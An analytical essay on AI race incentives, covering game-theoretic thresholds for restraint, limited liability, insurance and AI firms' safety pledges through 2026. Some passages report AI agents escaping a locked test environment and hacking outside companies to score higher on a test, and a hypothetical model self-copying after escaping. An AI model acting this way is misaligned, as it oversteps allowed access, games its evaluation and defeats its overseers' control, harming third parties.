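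*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, similarly objects that the prisoner's dilemma argument rests on a hidden assumption about how bad losing control would be. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against inferring incentives from behavior. Chess champions' aggressive play doesn't prove that there is a prize, even if it looks like a tournament. In the same way, people can rush to build AI even when rushing is against their own interests. Grace argues that the difference matters because the supposed need to win becomes an excuse for seriously harming other people and giving up on coordination.

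Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement whom *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, thinks restraint can't work as it did with nuclear weapons. He argues that a country can own a bomb without using it, but that on the safety advocates' own view, building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that holds back has no way to retaliate. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That threshold is right only if the loss from doom is no larger than the prize for winning. His other worry, that a rival might build in secret, is harder to answer, because in a stag hunt a firm should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

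### How likely is the rival to build anyway?

How confident it must be can be calculated. Let q be the chance that the rival builds if this firm abstains. As before, π is the probability that AGI is safe, V is its value, I is the cost of deployment and D is the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the firm is sure to win if it builds, and gets nothing if the rival wins. Its expected value is πV − (1 − π)D − I if it builds and −q(1 − π)D if it abstains, so building pays when:

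πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D

In the example, the left side is 65 and the right side is 90(1 − q), which gives the earlier threshold of about 28 percent. Tan in effect sets q at 100 percent, which makes the right side zero whatever the size of the catastrophe. At any lower value of q, the size of the catastrophe affects the result, and the effect can be large.

| Version of the example | Building pays if q is above |
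|---|---|
| 30% risk whoever builds, loss of 300 | 28% |
| Loss of 600 | 64% |
| Loss of 3,000 | 93% |
| Loss of 300, but the rival's system carries a 40% risk | 21% |
| Loss of 300, but the rival's system carries a 20% risk | 42% |
| Loss of 300, but the rival's system carries a 9% risk | 93% |

If building gave the firm only an even chance against a rival that also built, the first threshold would rise to about 43 percent. A firm that had no idea what its rival would do, and so set q at 50 percent, should still build.

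The disagreement with the racing models is therefore largely about q. Companies' behavior today is weak evidence about q, since a rival that is racing now may be doing so because this firm is. Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks about a joint pause at the World Economic Forum suggest that q could be lower than the current pace implies. But such remarks are easy to make, and neither man has to act on them unless the others stop.

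With several rivals, q is the chance that at least one of them builds. If four rivals decided independently, each would have to be less than 8 percent likely to build for q to stay below 28 percent. But companies that can see each other don't decide independently. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies firms that cannot restart after stopping, and assumes that the danger comes from pushing the technology further. In this model, if every firm sees every stop immediately, they all stop once the hazard is high enough. This holds for any number of firms, because each knows that the rest will see it stop and will then want to stop too. Such observation is easier when there are few labs, according to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, although the labs would still have to pay to set up and verify each deal.

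Whether shared danger holds rivals back depends on whether each firm can see the other stop and will then stop too. When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first falls behind because its rival keeps racing. If the news is slow enough, racing until catastrophe becomes an equilibrium. Doubt about the rival's rationality is worse. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that some firms are "crazy" and never stop, and define trust as a firm's belief that its rival is rational. At low trust, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. At intermediate trust, rational firms might all stop at once or might all race forever. At high trust, two rational firms become much less likely to race forever.

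In their numerical example, if news takes two years on average, trust is low below about 9 percent and high above about 17 percent. Those figures may look encouraging, but they come from an extraordinarily dangerous technology, with a 63 percent chance of catastrophe in each year of racing. (This takes the model's unit of time as a year.)

Faster news doesn't always help, because it also gives firms more reason to keep racing until they see that the rival has stopped. In the same example, with trust at about 8 percent, firms can stop together if news takes more than 2.3 years on average. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm is better off waiting for proof, so they race in every equilibrium. Restraint becomes possible again when the delay falls below about seven months. A partial inspection scheme could therefore be worse than none, though only within a narrow range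 of trust.

Even if a US law stopped American rivals, a company in the basic example would still want to build if it put the chance of a Chinese lab building anyway above 28 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks an arms control agreement would be very unstable because either side could too easily break out and race ahead to superintelligence, and each would fear that the other was about to. An essay in Time describes the worry that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one, for example in China, could control the future. In the table, the threshold falls to 21 percent when the rival's risk is 40 percent.

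These are beliefs about what China would do if the United States held back, and neither country has tried holding back. They may also help bring about the race they predict. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which participants recommended US government responses to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. If the Chinese government saw such a response, it would have less reason to expect American restraint. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation needs both a shared view that the danger outweighs the advantage and a way for each country to check what the other is doing.

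If a firm's restraint gives the world more time for safety research, a rival that builds later may build something less dangerous. Under Tan's safety function, doubling the research time cuts a 30 percent risk to 9 percent. A firm that expected its restraint to double the research time should hold back unless it was at least 93 percent sure that the rival would build. But if the rival would deploy on the same day regardless, holding back adds no research time, and the threshold stays at 28 percent.

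Delay also helps less if existing systems remain dangerous after everyone has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh consider this case at the end of *Racing to Ruin*. The firms bear the existing danger whether they stop or not, so only the additional danger from going further can restrain them. A severe hazard can't stop the race if it is the same at every level of technology. Raising the hazard equally at every level even prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect when they expect to lose everything soon.

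## The view that firms gain because others bear the loss

The winner in the two-firm example expects to lose 25 because a catastrophe would cost it 300. A real company might not have that much to lose. If the winner could lose only 100, it would expect to gain 35 (70 − 5 − 30) and would build AGI even without a rival. On this view, other people bear most of the loss, so a company can expect to gain from building AGI even though the bet is bad for society. This explains why a company would build AGI without assuming that it accepts losing bets or fears coming second.

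The main mechanism is limited liability. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but creditors and accident victims can't normally make them pay the rest of what the company owes. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion could release an AI system that would add $80 billion to its expected profit but carry a 2 percent chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. After such an accident, the firm would pay out everything it had and close. The owners' expected loss is $20 billion, so the release is worth 80 − 20 = $60 billion to them. The victims would bear the other $9 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $180 billion. For society as a whole, the expected value is 80 − 200 = −$120 billion, before counting any benefit to customers.

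The firm would go ahead at any risk below 8 percent (80/1,000), but the firm and the victims together would gain only if the risk was below 0.8 percent (80/10,000).

Consumer surplus could reverse the social result if customers expected to gain more than $120 billion, or one and a half times the firm's expected profit. If they gained only when there was no accident, that gain would have to exceed about $122 billion (120/0.98). But only the extra surplus from releasing the system now should count. If a year's delay would make the system safe, customers would lose only a year of benefits by waiting.

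### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a person or firm judgment-proof if it can't fully pay the damages a court awards against it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is thinking of building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk. Once it has built the plant, it may also spend too little on safety.

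These are separate mistakes, and a rule that corrects one may not correct the other. Suppose the AI firm could cut the risk from 2 to 1 percent by spending $15 billion on safety, which would prevent $100 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The safety work would reduce this firm's expected liability by only $10 billion, so the firm wouldn't do it. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If the court counted the safety work as proper care, the firm would avoid all $20 billion of its expected liability by spending $15 billion. Shavell shows more generally that the negligence rule gives judgment-proof firms a stronger incentive to be careful.

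But the firm would still release the system, and society would still expect to lose $35 billion before consumer surplus (80 − 15 − 100). A court would also have to decide what proper care is, which is difficult when engineers don't know how to make the technology safe.

Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, reviews the evidence from other industries in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. In one, the economist Judson Boomhower examined an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas. Small producers did less environmental damage once the requirement made it harder to escape liability through bankruptcy, while most large ones were unaffected.

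Large AI companies may be more like the large producers. Trout considered whether AI companies could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Trout thought the startups probably couldn't, except perhaps Anthropic, which was then worth about $60 billion and might be able to raise the money. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It had $131 billion on hand before the sale (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The company could now pay $20 billion, so only a far larger liability would make it judgment-proof.

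The company's market value is what its owners could lose, so it affects how careful they want the company to be. The money on hand is closer to what victims could collect, because much of the market value consists of future profits that a disaster might wipe out. The example is therefore optimistic in assuming that victims would receive the full $1 trillion.

### Creditors, desperate firms and managers

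Limited liability can also set shareholders against lenders. In a 1976 paper, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling showed that shareholders of an indebted firm can gain from a risk that makes the firm as a whole worth less. Suppose a firm owes 90 and can choose between a safe project that pays 100 and a gamble that pays either 150 or 30, with equal odds. The gamble pays 90 on average, 10 less than the safe project. But after the firm pays its debt, the shareholders keep 10 from the safe project and an average of 30 from the gamble. The gamble lowers the lenders' average repayment from 90 to 60.

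Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or restricting what the company does with their money. Most people an AI accident would harm have no contract with the company, so they can't do either.

Owners have the most to gain from gambling when their firm is close to failure, because they have little left to lose. If the AI firm were worth only $50 billion, its expected loss from the accident would be $1 billion instead of $20 billion. But fear of failure can make a firm more careful. In a model by Evans and Gilpatric that Trout describes, a firm that mainly fears bankruptcy from poor profits takes too little care, while one that mainly fears bankruptcy from an accident may take more care than is efficient.

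Anthropic isn't close to bankruptcy. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at +$3.9 billion. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and he interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Even a company with plenty of cash may be tempted to gamble like a failing one if it believes this.

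Owners might also expect the government to rescue their firm. Trout points out that governments can't credibly promise not to bail out a critical industry. If the firm in the example expected the government to save half its value, the release would be worth $70 billion to it instead of $60 billion.

Managers may want to take risks that their shareholders would refuse. Jensen and Meckling observed that a manager who owns a small part of a firm bears only a small part of the cost of what he enjoys at its expense. Suppose a release would cost shareholders $10 billion on average but might make the chief executive famous as the first person to build AGI. If he owns 1 percent of the firm, his share of the loss is $100 million, and he might think the fame or control was worth that. Unlike in the other cases, the firm would then be accepting an expected loss. Managers also tend to stay for only a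 few years, so a rare accident will probably happen after they leave.

Anthropic separates control from money to an unusual degree. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. The founders also have a large financial stake, and the share sale was expected to make all seven of them billionaires. With this control, they could turn down a dangerous release that ordinary shareholders wanted, or insist on one that shareholders feared. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and the company's legal form requires it to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects.

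### How much insurers could pay

Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", Nolan reports. Its current policies also "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Insurance didn't fully pay for a much smaller claim, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. In 2025, OpenAI had at most about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, Semafor reported.

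Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, but insurers' finances support this warning. Trout estimates that US property and casualty insurers have around $1.1 trillion in surplus to cover everything from house fires to plane crashes. The $10 trillion accident would be about nine times that. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and an AI catastrophe might cause damage in any of these ways.

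Without insurance, Anthropic would have to cover the cost with its own money from the first dollar, so it may be more careful than an insured company. Victims are the most exposed, because they might never receive full compensation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers AI's potential costs to shareholders but not to everyone else. He wants the company to publish a second statement about those other costs, some of which he thinks could eventually fall on shareholders too.

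### Making the firm count the harm

Compulsory insurance would solve the problem if insurers could cover the whole loss. A fair premium for the $10 trillion accident would be $200 billion, so the release would be worth −$120 billion to the firm, which is also its value to society before counting consumer surplus. Paying the full premium could make the firm too cautious. If customers stood to gain $150 billion, the release would be worth $30 billion to society, but the firm would cancel it because it couldn't collect the customers' gain.

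In practice, the largest policy a firm could buy is closer to $20 billion. Its fair premium would be $0.4 billion, and the accident would still bankrupt the firm, so buying the policy would reduce the release's value to the firm from $60 billion to $59.6 billion.

Insurance can also make firms less careful. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004) concludes that compulsory cover tends to encourage care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to discourage it when they can't. In an example from his 1986 paper, a utility with $200 million of its own at stake might pay for extra safety inspections. With a compulsory $1 billion policy, it might skip them if its insurer wouldn't notice. *Acting with AI* (2026) raises the same problem for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and proposes tying liability to checks such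 as whether someone has verified the limits on what an agent may do.

Trout is more hopeful about insurance, provided that the law requires the right kind. He would make the major developers buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer that they own together. The insurer would know its few customers well and could pay for safety research that benefits them all. But Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have underpriced risks to win business and helped their customers hide information.

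Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages for near misses, meaning accidents that a company can afford to pay for but that show it risked something far worse. The court would charge the company for the larger risk while it still had the money. In the example, the firm leaves victims with $180 billion of expected harm. If the release had a 20 percent chance of causing a near miss instead of a catastrophe, punitive damages of $900 billion would make the firm account for all of that harm.

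The idea has limits. In the example, the damages would have to exceed the firm's total value if the chance of a near miss were below 18 percent, which is nine times the chance of the catastrophe. Damages for near misses would also do nothing about a catastrophe that came without warning, and they would give companies a strong reason to conceal their near misses.

| Rule | Value of the release to the firm |
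|---|---|
| No liability | +$80 billion |
| Liability capped at $16 billion | +$79.7 billion |
| Liability up to the firm's full value | +$60 billion |
| The same, with $20 billion of compulsory insurance | +$59.6 billion |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $10 trillion | −$120 billion |
| Liability up to the firm's full value, plus $900 billion for a near miss | −$120 billion |

Other remedies depend less on the firm's wealth. Shavell suggests direct safety regulation, which can require precautions that liability wouldn't lead the firm to take. But a firm that obeys the rules doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it is still too willing to release a dangerous system. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have little money at stake. The law could also hold investors responsible, but this works best when they can influence the firm. Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy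 $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offering, but those shares carry no votes.

A rule that only firms with enough assets may operate would avoid the problem by definition. However, it would also exclude firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. No AI company could meet a requirement of $10 trillion. The liability that Tan proposes for the leader in a race has the same difficulty.

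### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Plant operators and their insurers said they needed the government to share the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance, committed the government to pay for part of the damage beyond that coverage, and capped the total that victims could claim.

Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a pool. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors have to contribute. As of 2024, the plant's own insurance covered $500 million, and the pool brought the total to roughly $16 billion. An operator that might have to pay for an accident at someone else's plant has a reason to care how safely others run their reactors. It has less reason to make its own plant safer than the average, since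 the charges are essentially the same whatever the risk at each plant, as Trout notes.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. But copying nuclear power's liability cap, set by the Price-Anderson Act, would make the problem in the example worse. The firm's expected liability would fall from $20 billion to about $0.3 billion, giving it even less reason to hold back. The Act makes it more certain that victims will be paid up to the cap, but it relies on safety regulators to prevent accidents.

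A pool would also be harder to create for AI. The US has more than 90 reactors but only a few companies building the most advanced AI. Five companies would have to contribute $2 trillion each to cover the accident in the example. The Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, adds government money to private insurance, but the combined minimum is only €1.5 billion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that insurers and victims may also disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

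The history of the Price-Anderson Act supports the view that firms take such risks when others bear the worst of the loss. The nuclear industry wanted the law's liability protection before it would go ahead. AI companies have gone ahead without a similar law, perhaps because bankruptcy already limits what they could lose.

### Which catastrophes fit

Liability works reasonably well when a company can pay for the harm it causes, as Merck did when it settled claims over its painkiller Vioxx. The view in this section applies to harm too large for a company to pay for. One of Trout's examples is an AI model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. An accident like this could bankrupt the company, while its owners and managers would survive and keep whatever wealth they held elsewhere.

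Human extinction is different because it would kill the owners and managers too, and limited liability can't protect them from that. In September 2026, a researcher who had just left Anthropic warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Suppose the 2 percent risk in the example were a risk of extinction, and a founder owned 1 percent of the firm. His share of the expected profit would be $0.8 billion, so he would gain by going ahead only if he valued his own survival at less than $40 billion (0.8/0.02). A founder who is already a billionaire would get little from another $800 million, so he might well refuse.

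Even so, he might be weighing only his own life and the lives of people close to him, not those of eight billion others. Sharing the danger gives him a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than society has. He might also believe that the risk is much lower than 2 percent.

Diversified shareholders, such as pension funds, have another reason to be careful, because a $10 trillion accident would damage many of the other companies in their portfolios. If those companies bore $3 trillion of the harm, the shareholders' expected loss would rise by $60 billion, which would cancel their whole gain from the release. They might therefore oppose a release even if it would be profitable for the AI company. But they would need enough votes to stop it, and at Anthropic the founders can use their special share to outvote them on most matters put to shareholders.

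## The companies' own case for staying in front, and their record

A founder who wouldn't gamble with his own life might still build AGI if he believed his company could make it safe, or at least safer than a rival would. If careful work can make the risk small, building AGI is better than having nobody build it. If the company is only safer than its rival, building AGI may still carry an expected loss, but a smaller one than letting the rival build it.

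In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that holding back would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer was to build carefully, succeed commercially and get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

In November, Amodei (2026) objected in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to people who talk about AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks they can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

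In the two-firm example, Amodei would dispute the 30 percent risk. If careful work cut the risk to 10 percent, the winner would expect to gain 55 compared with a world without AGI, instead of losing 25. The bet breaks even at a risk of about 24 percent. Amodei has put the chance that AI turns out extremely badly at 25 percent, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese account of a long report by The Information. At that risk, the winner would expect to lose 5. But his estimate is for AI development in general, so he can consistently believe that a careful company would face a much lower risk.

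In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable systems, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

### Pulling rivals upward

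Amodei says the race to the top is an attempt to change what other companies do, not a rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

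He admits there is a tension, because a company in the lead can do more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the whole field.

Extending the example shows when the strategy would reduce the danger. Suppose a careless firm would build AGI alone with a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. A careful firm, whose system would carry a 30 percent risk, joins the race and has an even chance of winning. The average risk falls to 35 percent. If competition then rushes both firms and raises each one's risk by more than 5 percentage points, the world would have been safer without the careful firm. If the careful firm's example also cuts its rival's risk by 6 points, competition can add up to 8 points before the benefit disappears. Nobody has measured either effect for AI companies, and Amodei's evidence about recruits concerns only the benefit.

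Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz uses this to argue that if Anthropic could raise standards from second place, it could avoid some of the acceleration that comes from leading.

According to Tan, OpenAI's Altman has justified releasing AI in stages as a way to let society get used to it, and has presented American-led, democratic AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Elon Musk said he founded xAI to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Google DeepMind's Hassabis has argued for acting together, both in his January remark about a joint pause and when he called the direction of Amodei's September essay correct.

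### The saviour premium

Tan gives a formula for the saviour premium, the extra reason to race that comes from thinking a rival less careful. Let π_self be the chance that the firm's own AGI is safe and π_rival the chance that its rival's is. If the follower gets none of the value, the advantage of leading over following is:

L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the premium. A firm that puts its own risk at 30 percent and its rival's at 40 percent believes it is 10 points safer, so its premium is 300 × 0.1 = 30. This premium accounts for the rise from 65 to 95 found earlier.

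The size of the catastrophe cancelled out when the firms were equally safe, but when a firm thinks it is safer than its rival, a larger catastrophe makes it keener to race. If the loss were 3,000, the premium would be 300. Tan concludes that the people most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to race if they also distrust their rivals. Deployment costs 5, so a firm that thought itself more than 1.7 points safer than its rival would want to deploy first even if AGI earned it nothing.

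But a company that starts out safer than its rival may not stay safer. Suppose it has to cut corners to keep ahead of a rival whose system carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. If it cared only about the catastrophe and the cost of deployment, it would let the rival win once its own risk passed about 38 percent. If it also wants the prize of 100, it will prefer to lead until its own risk reaches about 54 percent, so it could still have a reason to race after becoming more dangerous than its rival.

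The argument also gives any firm that believes it a reason to race, whether or not it is true. Suppose each of two firms estimates its own risk at 30 percent and the other's at 40 percent, when both are really 35 percent. Each thinks leading is worth 95 more than following, when the true figure is 60, so their distrust of each other makes both more eager to race. Each also expects winning to leave it 25 worse off than in a world without AGI, when the correct figure is 45.

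Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as three leaders who justify going faster by their belief that they are more careful than others. All three could be right about the Chinese government, but they can't all be right about one another. Musk was comparing himself with OpenAI and Google, and Amodei has long worried that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI, according to 凤凰网.

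Tan links this problem to the "unilateralist's curse", a term from 2016 work by Bostrom and colleagues. When several people can each take a risky step alone, whether anyone takes it depends on the most optimistic person. If five firms judged their own safety independently, and each was as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic, the chance that at least one was too optimistic would be 97 percent. The most optimistic firm would also be the most willing to deploy.

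Outsiders could reduce the problem by comparing the companies' safety work, but the companies would have to let them see it. If the race to the top succeeds and rivals copy the careful company's practices, that company will no longer be much safer than they are and will have lost most of the justification for its lead.

### The record up to July 2026

A company that is sincere about safety should sometimes give up something valuable for it. AI companies have sometimes done this, but in several cases a company dropped a promise when competition made it harder to keep.

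In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping highly capable AI under control, after the team's two leaders resigned. Tan cites this as evidence that companies trade safety for speed. Several safety researchers who left that year complained that release schedules took priority over their work. The departures are better evidence than the closure, because a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere.

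In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", it wrote, in a passage that Futurism quotes.

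This is the reasoning of the firm that compares leading with letting its rival build instead, and it may well be correct. But the original promise was useful mainly because it applied while rivals were still racing, and Anthropic withdrew it for that situation. The physicist Max Tegmark replied, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, that AI companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

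Early in 2026, Anthropic also gave up a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It wanted a written promise that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to list the company as a supply-chain risk. The contract was worth about 2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, which 虎嗅网's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026) puts at $9 billion. Being listed could cost the company much more. But Anthropic's stand also won it customers, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days that followed.

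On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic said Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

OpenAI had a more immediate reason to stop. On July 21, it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training its models. This is a clear case of a company stopping without waiting for its rivals, although OpenAI had just lost control of its own systems and could hardly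 have continued as before.

Tan predicts that a small disaster won't slow a race unless it changes what the players can win or lose. Yet the incident led OpenAI to pause and helped persuade Amodei that the whole industry should slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the pause didn't end the race. By late September, OpenAI was launching products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent.

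That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

The petition shows that many people inside the companies see the race as a trap, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. A company's staff have an interest in believing that their employer can't stop by itself. Altman also helped draft the text, so it wasn't purely a challenge to management.

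### Promises in Washington

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for other companies, but it did not make a similar commitment to limit its pace.

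Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so there is much more to study. He now believes that one or two extra years of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Open Magazine's *Super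 Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering giving it legal force.

Audits could help rivals trust one another by making progress harder to hide. But Basu sums up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. A signatory can pass every audit while developing AI as fast as before. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

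That same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI showed restraint in July after ignoring a chance to be careful when it would have had to sacrifice less.

OpenAI also said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay didn't mean going without money. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale, which people close to its plans also defended on safety grounds, because a public company has to disclose more and faces more outside scrutiny.

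Anthropic told investors less about slowing down in its October prospectus than Amodei had told the public. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. The company's core plan is still to use AI to improve AI, because it fears losing to its rivals otherwise. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

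Companies must tell investors in a prospectus what could hurt the business, so they naturally write at length about the danger of falling behind. Anthropic must also weigh its public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose allows its directors to slow down at shareholders' expense but doesn't oblige them to choose any particular speed.

### Slowing down alone

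Five weeks later, Anthropic did act on its own, postponing the start of training for its next model from November to at least January. The delay of at least six weeks was mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' aims. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

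The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 people, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers, to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei described the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic's policy on waiting gives an unusually direct view of competitive pressure. Once the company has trained a model more advanced than any before it, it will wait 14 days before using it to help make later models more capable, though safety work can begin at once. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every company at the frontier. The wait Anthropic will accept alone is therefore between about a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants for everyone. The difference could mean that Anthropic thinks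 waiting is valuable but fears its rivals won't wait, or that it wants credit for restraint while giving up little.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but it would be hard to argue from this rise that the company had accepted an expected loss for its shareholders, and protecting a model from theft is good for business as well as safety.

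### What the restraint cost

In October, Amodei publicly debated Anthropic's record with Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Amodei listed nine decisions from the previous year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The decision that seems to have set it back most in the race was its handling of its Mythos models. Anthropic had the models in February but limited access to a small group of partners working on cyber defense until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks and released them generally. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", Amodei wrote in a post reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

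Other items on the list included biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic, its support for a California safety law, and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. It had also given 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. (If a firm in the example gave 5 percent of the prize to the public, the advantage of leading would fall only from 65 to 61.5.)

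*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Calvin's own list, which also had nine items. They included $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the loss of the unilateral commitment to stop. Calvin also cited a second safety framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally, and the company's comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".

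Amodei answered that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and that the company changed its safety policies because it needed flexibility. He agreed that it could have handled some matters better, including the comment about second place. That comment is hard to reconcile with his later footnote saying that a company can pull others upward without leading.

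The spending is the more serious problem for his case. Delaying a product by four months hurts a company's customers and revenue, but the company can still use the model to develop the next one. A delay in training or in using models for research would therefore be better evidence than a delayed release that Anthropic would give up its place in the race.

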